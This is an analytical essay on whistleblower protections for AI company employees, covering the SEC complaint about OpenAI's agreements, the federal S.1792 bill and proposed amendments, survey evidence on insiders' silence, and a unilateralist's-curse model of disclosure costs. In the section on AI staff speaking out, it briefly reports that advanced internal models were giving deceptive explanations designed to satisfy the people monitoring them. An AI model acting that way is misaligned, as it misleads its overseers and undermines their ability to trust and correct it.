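In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule. According to their letter, which The Washington Post published, staff had to waive whistleblower compensation and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also objected that a ban on disparagement did not exempt reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to examine all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected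 the right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC had apparently announced no penalty by December 2026. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so this doesn't show that it rejected the complaint. OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence for at least the exit release that Vox published, which allowed reports to agencies. The demand for prior consent, if the letter described it correctly, would be much harder to defend.

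Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, the researcher would have gained little, because the rule covers only contact with the SEC about securities. A company could forbid her to tell any other agency that a model might help attackers and still comply with the rule.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A pending bill would create the first federal protection written for AI staff. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S.1792, covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report three kinds of things:

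- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Under the bill, workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. A reasonable belief would be enough. The bill would not protect workers who tell the press or an outside evaluator.

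Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard to SB 53's because the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Federal employees have worked under similar wording for decades, and courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that form emotional attachments with users and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee's report of this would probably fall short of California's threshold but could meet the federal bill's.

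To win a claim, the employee would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment, even if it wasn't the main cause. The company would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. In a case like Aschenbrenner's, the company would have to prove not only that he had broken a rule but also that it would have dismissed a colleague with no history of criticism for the same thing.

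An employee who won would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Federal law largely prevents states from banning forced arbitration themselves, so the ban would add protection even in California.

The bill would give whistleblowers six years to sue, a period that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) compares favourably with the three years that federal employees generally have. But they could sue only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill takes its rules for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days to file. Unless a court read the bill more generously, someone who spent four months looking for a new job before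 consulting a lawyer could be too late.

The bill would also help the researcher less than it would help some of her colleagues. No federal law clearly required the test, so she would have to argue that the false release notes deceived consumers or investors, or explain under the danger standard how an untested model poses a "specific" danger.

### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to its health, education and labor committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action.

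That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, in a 50–46 vote that needed 60 to pass. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Democrats objected to the bill's funding level and to military action involving Iran, so the failure had nothing to do with whistleblowers.

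In late September Grassley sought to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. In the Senate's last week before the election campaign, objections blocked several bills, including one on children's online safety, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). S.1792 did not pass either, and Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November.

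At the start of December the amendment had not become law, but it might still pass, because lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the year-end defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If it fails, S.1792 will expire with the current Congress in early January, and a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it. Its chances should then improve, since Democrats will control both chambers and three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

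Another bill could weaken California's protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of the bill's authors was reworking it in November so that it would override only less strict state laws. Which version passes matters to the researcher even if neither touches SB 53's whistleblower clauses, because her best argument is that the company broke a duty to follow its own framework. If Congress removed that duty without replacing it, she would no longer have a breach to report.

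### Proposed amendments

The most detailed critique of S.1792 comes from supporters of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group.

The bill provides double "back pay" but does not define the term. Gitau and colleagues think it would probably cover vested equity and might cover unvested equity, but there is little case law, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

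If the researcher earns a salary of $300,000, loses her job and $2 million of unvested equity, and wins after two years without other work, she has lost $2.6 million. Double back pay would be $1.2 million, or 46% of her loss, if it covers only salary, and $5.2 million if it also covers equity. The shortfall under a salary-only award is smaller for a typical engineer. According to the analysis, median pay at Anthropic is about $557,000, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Doubling the non-equity pay would replace roughly the whole package. Uncertainty about whether back pay includes equity therefore mostly hurts people whose shares have risen sharply in value, who tend to be the longest-serving and best-informed.

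Gitau and colleagues would have the law presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. California already does this for reports of illegal conduct. The presumption would help the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections, if a court counted those objections as a protected report. A company could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to retaliate, though it would have to keep a known critic on staff until then. The EU's presumption has no such deadline.

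Withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation. If she had lost her immigration status or was about to, and made a credible showing that retaliation was the cause, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This help would start when she files the complaint, which makes sense because an H-1B worker has little time after a dismissal. Gitau and colleagues also cite the POWER Act as precedent, which is less convincing because Congress never passed it. Opponents would also point out that a dismissed worker would have a reason to file a weak complaint in order to stay.

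**Outside evaluators.** METR's staff may see that a company reported only its flattering results, but they work for METR, so S.1792 doesn't protect them from the company. The proposed amendment would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress closed a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by extending it to subsidiaries, after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The amendment has become more urgent since OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to their internal systems. However, it might not stop a company from quietly declining to renew an evaluator's access, which is probably the punishment evaluators fear most.

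The bill puts the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" before its danger standard, and Gitau and colleagues want the phrase deleted. It would require a whistleblower to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The phrase also creates a problem for people who report internally first, as companies ask. An employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it can't yet claim that the company has failed to respond, so on a literal reading the bill would not yet protect her.

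They would also protect reports that a company broke a state's AI law. This would help the researcher more than any of the other changes, because the duty to follow a published framework comes from California law.

**Contracts.** S.1792 stops a company from enforcing an NDA against a protected disclosure, as section 43J does. The proposed amendment copies Rule 21F-17 and would ban agreements that employees could reasonably read as forbidding such a disclosure. In the earlier DeepMind example, most of the deterrent came from the prospect of a lawsuit that the employee would win, so banning the clause should do more good than only making it unenforceable.

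Public disclosure would be protected if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. The last condition is too loose. Many people at OpenAI could reasonably have believed this after the October dismissals, and they would then have been free to bypass even regulators that had done nothing to lose their trust.

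### The case against wider protection

Companies worry most that staff would take trade secrets to competitors or publish details of a dangerous ability. These are strong objections to the proposal on going public, but weaker ones to S.1792 as introduced, which doesn't protect telling a competitor or a newspaper. The bill also covers only "lawful" acts, so a company could still pursue an employee who stole files.

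Government recipients can leak too. S.1792 would let an employee disclose details of a model's design or security weaknesses to any of 535 members of Congress, few of whom have staff who could judge the information or store it safely. LawAI suggests designating an office experienced in handling such material, which could also reassure employees that someone competent would read their reports. S.1792 does not create such an office, but adding one would answer much of the security objection, particularly if reports containing technical secrets had to go there.

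The bill may also leave employees exposed to trade-secret lawsuits. The immunity in federal trade-secret law covers reports of a suspected breach of law, so an employee who tells a senator about a danger that breaks no law might be protected from dismissal but not from such a lawsuit.

Employers also fear that poor performers will report concerns to protect themselves from dismissal. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff dismisses 200 of them in a year for poor work, and ten of those expect it and report a safety concern first. With a 90-day presumption, the company would have to meet a demanding standard to justify each of the ten dismissals. It would probably keep one or two people it should have let go, or pay them to leave. However, California employers have been subject to such a presumption since 2024, and AI companies have kept growing there.

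A bad motive does not make a report wrong. If a weak employee tries to save her job by reporting a test that really was skipped, the public benefits as much as if she had reported it out of conscience. The company is harmed by having to keep her, but that harm is different from the harm of a mistaken disclosure.

The proposed penalties are harder to justify. Gitau and colleagues would allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison for managers who knowingly retaliate, with sentences of up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $500 million for one wrongful dismissal. A fine that large would get executives' attention, but it might also make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever raised a concern. They might also avoid hiring or promoting people who seem likely to raise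 one, which would be much harder to detect than a dismissal.

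## Evidence on how often insiders stay silent or speak in error

OpenAI's old exit terms show why nobody can simply count silent employees. More than 500 people may have signed them, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, but the terms were secret. Before Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, anyone looking for public complaints about the terms would have found none and might have concluded that staff didn't object.

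To measure underdisclosure, researchers would need to know what share of warranted disclosures employees make. Some disclosures are visible because they reach newspapers, courts or regulators, but outsiders don't know about most of the ones employees could have made and didn't. Researchers work around this by surveying witnesses anonymously about whether they reported what they saw, studying events that expose wrongdoing even if no insider speaks, and checking whether more people come forward when speaking becomes less risky. Most of this work comes from industries other than AI.

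### What 30 famous whistleblowers can show

People who speak out are much easier to study than people who stay silent. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and recorded details such as the person's motives and what happened to their career.

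| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Someone retaliated against the whistleblower | 57–67% |
| Speaking harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Speaking made little or no difference to their career | 23–40% |
| Speaking helped their career | 17–30% |
| They sought anonymity | 13% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |

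Because the record has gaps, each range runs from the figure if every unclear case is a no to the figure if every one is a yes. The ranges don't include sampling error, which is large with 30 cases. Even if the lists represented all whistleblowers, the lower retaliation figure of 57% would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 75%.

All 30 people made successful disclosures, so the 43% in the table counts those who feared retaliation and spoke anyway. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, it can't show how many others stayed silent out of fear.

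The retaliation rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose 100 employees each discover wrongdoing. Half have vindictive bosses, who punish 90% of those who speak, and half have tolerant bosses, who punish 10%. Employees know their bosses, so only two of those with vindictive bosses speak, compared with 20 of those with tolerant bosses. About 17% of the 22 who speak suffer retaliation, but if all 100 had spoken, half would have. A sample of speakers can therefore make speaking look much safer than it would have been for the people who stayed silent.

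Publicity creates a bias in the opposite direction, because a newspaper is more likely to write about a whistleblower whose employer fired her than about one whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem. I doubt that anyone could work out from these cases which bias is larger.

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a collection of cases from AI and big technology companies, with six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports. That makes 73% of the cases anonymous, a figure that reflects the choice of famous cases.

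The sample is more useful for showing how whistleblowing unfolds. Half of the 30 first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of SEC award recipients had tried to report internally. Counting every private report as a missing disclosure would therefore exaggerate how often insiders stay silent.

### How much goes unreported in other industries

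Surveys of witnesses at least include people who said nothing. The New Zealand Ombudsman (2026), an official who receives reports of wrongdoing, ran an online survey in April 2026 in which 24% of respondents said they had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work. Only 37% of those witnesses had made a protected disclosure. A year earlier, half had. Reporting habits probably don't change that fast, so either figure could be several points off. Some of the other 63% may have told a manager without thinking of it as a protected disclosure.

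American figures are similar. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, of whom 22% had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work. A third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

Outten & Golden also describes survey results in which nine in ten employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, but half of those who had actually witnessed it stayed silent. If AI researchers were asked whether they would speak up, far more would probably say yes than would actually do it. Of the witnesses who didn't report, 52% doubted that their employer would act. Such doubt seems to be about as common as fear of punishment, which gets more attention in arguments about whistleblowing.

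People who report can also be pressured beforehand to stay silent. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 board members, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories in 2023–24. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that 54% of those who had used a whistleblowing hotline said they had faced pressure not to.

Surveys still depend on what people notice and admit. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided this problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) by studying the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators examined them much more closely. If these companies had committed fraud about as often as others, the extra frauds found among them show how many normally stay hidden. The researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light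 in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

The remaining two-thirds are not all cases in which an employee knew and kept quiet, because in some the only insiders who knew were probably the people committing the fraud. The extra scrutiny must also have missed some cases, so the true share that comes to light could be lower than a third.

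*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier study by the same economists, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the SEC or the auditors did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That is higher than the retaliation rate in Beri and Baker's sample, though the 82% figure is based on the employees' own allegations.

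### What happens when speaking becomes cheaper

If fear of losing a job keeps people silent, making dismissal less costly should produce more reports. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) using unemployment benefits, which American states set themselves and change at different times. When a state raised its benefits, employees there filed more complaints about workplace safety. This is much better evidence of silence than any survey, because higher benefits gave employees little reason to see more hazards. Some of them must have been keeping quiet about hazards they already knew of.

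Contracts also appear to discourage people from speaking. After 2018, California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted NDAs that hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, found that reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously, became more negative after the laws passed. Some reviewers had apparently held back because of what they had signed, even though anonymity already made them hard to punish. But warning job applicants about a bad workplace is very different from telling an official about a skipped test.

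Financial rewards also seem to make insiders more likely to speak. In the 2010 fraud study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The American government buys a lot of health care, and a federal law entitles whistleblowers to a share of what the government recovers from those who defraud it. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

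Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens moral motives. In their own sample of 30 whistleblowers, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive and 27% a financial one. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show what happens when rewards are widely available.

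### Surveys of AI company staff

The evidence from AI companies is much thinner. Gantt refers to an anonymous survey in 2024 in which many employees of leading AI companies expressed worry about their employers' approach. He probably means a project by Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had asked to study the risks of advanced AI, since the year and the companies match. If so, "survey" overstates what Gladstone did. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone's staff talked to more than 200 experts, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They passed on concerns without naming the people who raised them, and the published account gives no percentages.

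The interviews add a reason for silence that has little to do with punishment. Gladstone's chief executive told Perrigo that many of the people who raised concerns thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Such an employee may be right to stay quiet if managers listen to her, but she may also keep expecting influence for years without ever having much.

AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders comes closer to measuring something. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in August 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode:

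- 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- All of them doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch gave percentages without the number of respondents, which matters a lot for the last result. If ten people answered and all ten agreed, the true share among AI staff could be as low as 74%, even if the ten were a random sample. With a hundred, it would be at least 97%. The sample was not random, since AIWI sent links through its own network and then put out a public call. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. But they should also know more about such groups, so the share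 of AI staff who don't know where to get help may be even higher than 90%.

In a survey quote published by AIWI, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official channels. According to AIWI, a former insider also said that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, some employees will avoid learning how to report.

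AIWI has since developed a more careful survey with Coventry University and was still collecting responses in June 2026. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only people who work at these companies should be able to answer. According to AIWI, it also asks about concerns that respondents could have raised. The number of such concerns is roughly what every other source is missing.

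*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This fits the other evidence, but "AI workers" can include anyone who builds products with AI, and keeping quiet in one meeting is a milder form of silence than never telling anyone.

### The case that AI staff are not silent

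Events in 2026 gave reason to doubt that AI employees are afraid to speak. In July, staff of the leading companies published Pacing the Frontier, a call for slower AI development that Jasmine Wang and 1,385 others eventually signed, according to thezvi. The signatories, who included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked in particular for tools to slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

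Most of the signatories also gave their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 were named and 267 (24%) were anonymous. About half of those who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter were anonymous, including all four of the then-current OpenAI employees, according to AIWI. The comparison suggests that staff became bolder in two years, but it doesn't prove it, because the 2026 letter was easier to sign.

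In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. More lawmakers reacted than had to earlier statements from AI staff, including some who rarely take part in AI debates.

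The reaction inside the companies is more ambiguous. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and reports that another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Two messages are weak evidence, but if many people at Anthropic had been saying this to each other for months, they had been holding back even an opinion until one person, who was leaving, said it publicly.

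AI staff also talk to reporters. A dozen employees of several companies told The Irish Times about the discussions that followed Coxon's resignation. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some of what they described was not public. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal models were reportedly giving deceptive explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

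### Opinions and hidden facts

Nearly all of what people said under their own names in these examples was opinion. Hubinger revealed nothing about Anthropic's models, and his estimate was not far from what researchers outside the companies had been saying for years. Fortune reported that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. Company leaders have said similar things. So an employee can state such a view under her own name without revealing anything her employer wanted to hide.

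Platformer covered the "right to warn" letter under the headline *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The dangers in the letter, such as misinformation and loss of control over AI systems, were already familiar. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more.

A thousand signatures on open letters are good evidence that companies tolerate general worry, but weak evidence of how many specific problems their staff are hiding. The researcher who found the missing cyberattack test could sign every such letter without the public learning that the test was missing. The letters may even mislead people slightly, because an outsider who sees many employees speaking freely may assume that any serious problem would come out too.

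Anonymous leaks are better evidence because they contain hidden facts, but they are more likely to reveal facts that many people know. If 500 employees have seen a model give deceptive explanations, one of them can tell a reporter and be fairly confident of escaping notice. Only about ten people know about the missing test, and OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra article showed how hard a company may look. Problems that only a handful of people know about, which will often include skipped tests, are therefore the most likely to stay hidden.

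One such problem came out by accident. Two OpenAI employees had not stayed silent about monitoring, since they had warned executives, but the public heard about their warning only after the Hugging Face breach. The breach made outsiders look closely at one company, which uncovered the warning roughly as Andersen's collapse had uncovered fraud.

### How often disclosure is mistaken

Mistaken disclosures should be easier to count than silence, because each leaves a trace and the company has a motive to point out the mistake. The existing figures are still poor.

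The figures critics could quote most easily, the SEC's counts of tips and awards, are close to useless as a measure of how often insiders are wrong. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker, or about one person for every 530 tips. But the SEC reported that two people had sent more than 14,000 of those tips. Awards also come years after the tip and only when a case leads to more than $1 million in penalties, so a tip can be accurate and useful without earning anything. The comparison is a decent measure of how much sorting a whistleblower office has to do.

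Company hotlines give a more realistic picture. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for employers, has reported in recent years that its typical client confirms a little under half of the reports it investigates. Many of the rest are unproven rather than false, and the companies are judging complaints about themselves. The 134 Australian companies that answered a questionnaire from the country's corporate regulator had received 8,095 disclosures in a year, or about 60 each (ASIC, 2025). A mistaken report usually does little harm if it stays inside the company, though it typically takes up some of an investigator's time and may be unpleasant for whoever it accuses.

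Bad motives are common among whistleblowers but don't seem to predict error very well. In Beri and Baker's sample of successful whistleblowers, at least a third held a grudge. Beri and Baker also argue that false reports damage compliance mainly when they lead to penalties. If innocent companies were punished often enough, they would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them. An office that checks tips before acting avoids most of this harm.

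The evidence from AI companies is only anecdotal. The clearest mistaken disclosure is probably Blake Lemoine's. In 2022 Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA was sentient. He raised this internally, and Google reviewed his evidence and rejected the claim. He then went to The Washington Post and published transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot, and Google dismissed him. Most experts thought he was wrong. The case is very close to the unilateralist's curse, since many people at Google had access to the chatbot and the most convinced of them decided for everyone. The harm seems to have been limited to some confused news coverage and embarrassment for Google.

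Leaks of the technology itself could do more damage. In early 2023, someone posted the files of Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and Meta could not get them back. Meta released the next version for free a few months later, so it is hard to argue that the leak was a disaster. A leak of a model that could plan cyberattacks would be more serious. Nobody outside the rival companies can tell whether the article about Astra did any harm.

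Nobody seems to have compiled a list of harmful AI disclosures comparable to AIWI's list of whistleblowers. A short list would not prove that such disclosures are rare, because fear of retaliation must prevent some harmful disclosures as well as useful warnings. If companies removed that fear, mistaken disclosures would increase too, but the existing anecdotes are not enough to estimate by how much.

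### Which figures transfer to AI companies

Someone writing rules for AI companies still needs numbers, and some of these are much safer to borrow than others.

| Finding elsewhere | What it is worth for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Half to two-thirds of witnesses don't formally report | A rough starting point for clear misconduct |
| About a third of corporate frauds come to light | The method is useful, the number is not |
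| 57–67% of famous whistleblowers suffer retaliation | Relevant to named, public disclosures, and probably too high for a quiet internal report |
| Higher unemployment benefits bring more complaints | The direction carries over, the size does not |
| Limits on NDAs make anonymous reviews more negative | The direction probably carries over |
| Employees expose more fraud where the law pays them | Doubtful without large penalties to share |
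| Companies confirm a little under half of hotline reports | Relevant to internal channels only |

Of these, the share of silent witnesses matters most. I would guess that silence about the kind of gap the researcher found is more common than the surveys suggest, though no measurement supports that. The witnesses in the New Zealand survey had seen what they considered serious wrongdoing, while her gap may have an innocent explanation, and she has far more money at stake. On the other hand, silence may be less common at AI companies because many people there took their jobs out of concern for safety and their chief executives talk openly about danger.

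The money at stake is also why the size of the benefit effect doesn't transfer to AI researchers. Unemployment insurance in California has paid at most $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700. That helps a warehouse worker, but it replaces about 0.6% of the researcher's $2 million in unvested equity. Rewards would also be small relative to her equity. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalty, and SB 53 allows penalties of at most $1 million per violation, so even if California copied the SEC's scheme, one violation would earn her no more than $300,000.

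At least two-thirds of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Even a report made within a year could come too late if it concerns an AI model that the company will replace in six months.

AI companies could provide better figures than any of these. AIWI compared six of them and found that none published how many reports its internal channel received or what happened to them. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could repeat the Andersen study on a small scale. If in a year they found 20 serious problems that some employees already knew about, and employees had reported eight of them through any channel, the reporting rate would be 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because the problems that are easiest for evaluators to find are also the easiest for staff to report.

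## Comparing silence and mistaken disclosure in a simple model

A simple model helps show how much personal loss from disclosing would be useful and at what point that loss starts to do more harm than good, but it can't supply the missing counts of silent insiders and mistaken disclosures.

### The curse as a formula

Bostrom and colleagues took the idea of the unilateralist's curse from auctions. When many bidders estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably overestimated. Similarly, the insider who is most optimistic about a disclosure determines whether it happens.

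In their model, N people each consider the same act. The act has a true value to the public, V, which nobody knows and which may be negative. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error of her own, and she acts if the estimate is above zero. Acting costs her nothing. An AI company employee does pay a price, so the version here adds a personal cost, c, and she speaks only if her estimate is higher than c. The chance that at least one person speaks is then

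1 − Φ((c − V) / σ)^N

where:

- N is the number of insiders who could disclose.
- V is the true value of the disclosure to the public. It is positive for a warranted disclosure and negative for a harmful one.
- σ (sigma) is the typical size of an insider's error. About two-thirds of estimates fall within σ of V.
- c is the personal cost of speaking, in the same units as V.
- Φ (phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

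An insider stays silent if her error is smaller than c − V. Dividing c − V by σ expresses it in standard deviations, and Φ converts that into the probability that she stays silent. If the insiders' errors are independent, the probability that all N stay silent is this probability raised to the power N. The probability that at least one speaks is one minus the result.

Suppose ten people know about the missing cyberattack test, σ is 1, and a public post would do harm, with V = −1. If speaking carries no penalty, each person stays silent with probability 84.1%. All ten stay silent with probability 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the harmful post appears about 82% of the time. If only four people know, the chance of a harmful post is about 50%.

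Suppose instead that the disclosure is warranted, with V = +1. Each insider has a 16% chance of wrongly staying silent, but the public loses out only if all ten do, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that one optimist is enough to release something harmful, while a useful act is lost only if everyone is too cautious.

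### Adding a personal cost

The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten speaks as the personal cost rises.

| Personal cost (c) | Harmful disclosure (V = −1) | Warranted disclosure (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | 5% | 96% |
| 2 | 1% | 82% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 21% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 1% |

A cost of 1 removes most of the curse while preventing almost no warranted disclosures. Above 2, hardly any harmful disclosures remain, so raising the cost further mostly prevents warranted ones. If opportunities for harmful and warranted disclosure are equally common, a cost of 3 produces about as many total errors as no cost at all.

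With ten insiders, the two errors are equally likely at a cost near 1.6, when each happens about 4% of the time. With three insiders, they are equally likely at a cost near 0.87, and each happens about 9% of the time. With one insider, that cost is zero because there is no curse to correct. A cost that suits a problem known to ten people is therefore too high for one known to three.

Bostrom and colleagues asked a different question and reached a similar level of caution. They calculated how high an estimate of V each member of a group should require before acting, if everyone wanted the best result for the public and V itself came from a bell curve centred on zero. They got 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten. A personal loss of that size would have the same effect on who speaks, though nobody chose its size for that purpose.

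*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a 2017 blog post, suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires. If so, extra caution would do harm. Suppose modesty leads every insider to require an estimate above 1.5, and each also faces a personal cost of 1.6. An insider will then speak only if her estimate is above 3.1, and a warranted disclosure will happen 16% of the time.

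### What the cost is in dollars

Using these results requires converting money into the model's units. In the earlier example, the researcher would give up $20,000 of her own money to warn the public. If her warning is the warranted disclosure in the table, one unit of cost is $20,000. The most useful cost for ten insiders, about 1.6, is then an expected loss of $32,000. She would face that loss if she had $2 million of vested equity and thought there was a 1.6% chance that the company would cancel it.

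A 10% chance of cancellation is an expected loss of $200,000, or a cost of 10. At that cost, there is practically no chance that any of the ten speaks. The lowest expected loss in the dismissal example was $71,000, or a cost of about 3.6, at which a warranted disclosure happens about 5% of the time.

On these figures, the pressure at AI companies is well above the useful level. But the $20,000 is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the researcher and her colleagues would each give up $100,000, the same 10% threat is a cost of only 2, and one of them would speak 82% of the time. Some people in the field would give up more, since Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. But the model has ten insiders, so it depends on what ordinary colleagues would sacrifice, and the people who became famous for speaking are a poor guide to that.

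### Poor judgement and shared mistakes

In the table, a typical error is the same size as the true value. If insiders' errors are twice as large (σ = 2), a cost of 3 no longer looks excessive, because at that cost harmful disclosures happen 21% of the time and warranted ones 82%. Someone who thinks employees judge the public interest very badly therefore has a consistent reason to want a high cost of speaking.

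It also assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently. Colleagues at the same company have read the same documents and heard the same explanations from managers, so their errors will be partly correlated. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as a misleading briefing, and the rest is independent.

| | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
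|---|---|---|
| Harmful disclosure, no personal cost | 82% | 54% |
| Warranted disclosure, cost of 2 | 82% | 54% |
| Warranted disclosure, cost of 3 | 21% | 13% |
| Cost at which the two errors are equally likely | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Chance of each error at that cost | 4% | 11% |

Shared errors weaken both the curse and the protection against silence. With less of a curse to correct, the useful personal penalty for disclosing is smaller. If all ten people make exactly the same error, they behave like one person. In that case, any personal penalty makes outcomes worse if harmful and warranted opportunities are equally common.

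Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that real people have overlapping information, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex. They added that shared pessimism about acting could offset the curse, though they thought such cases might be rare. Such pessimism may be more common inside an AI company, where staff who believe their employer is the careful one will tend to underestimate the value of exposing it. In the formula, this has the same effect as raising the personal cost of disclosure for all of them.

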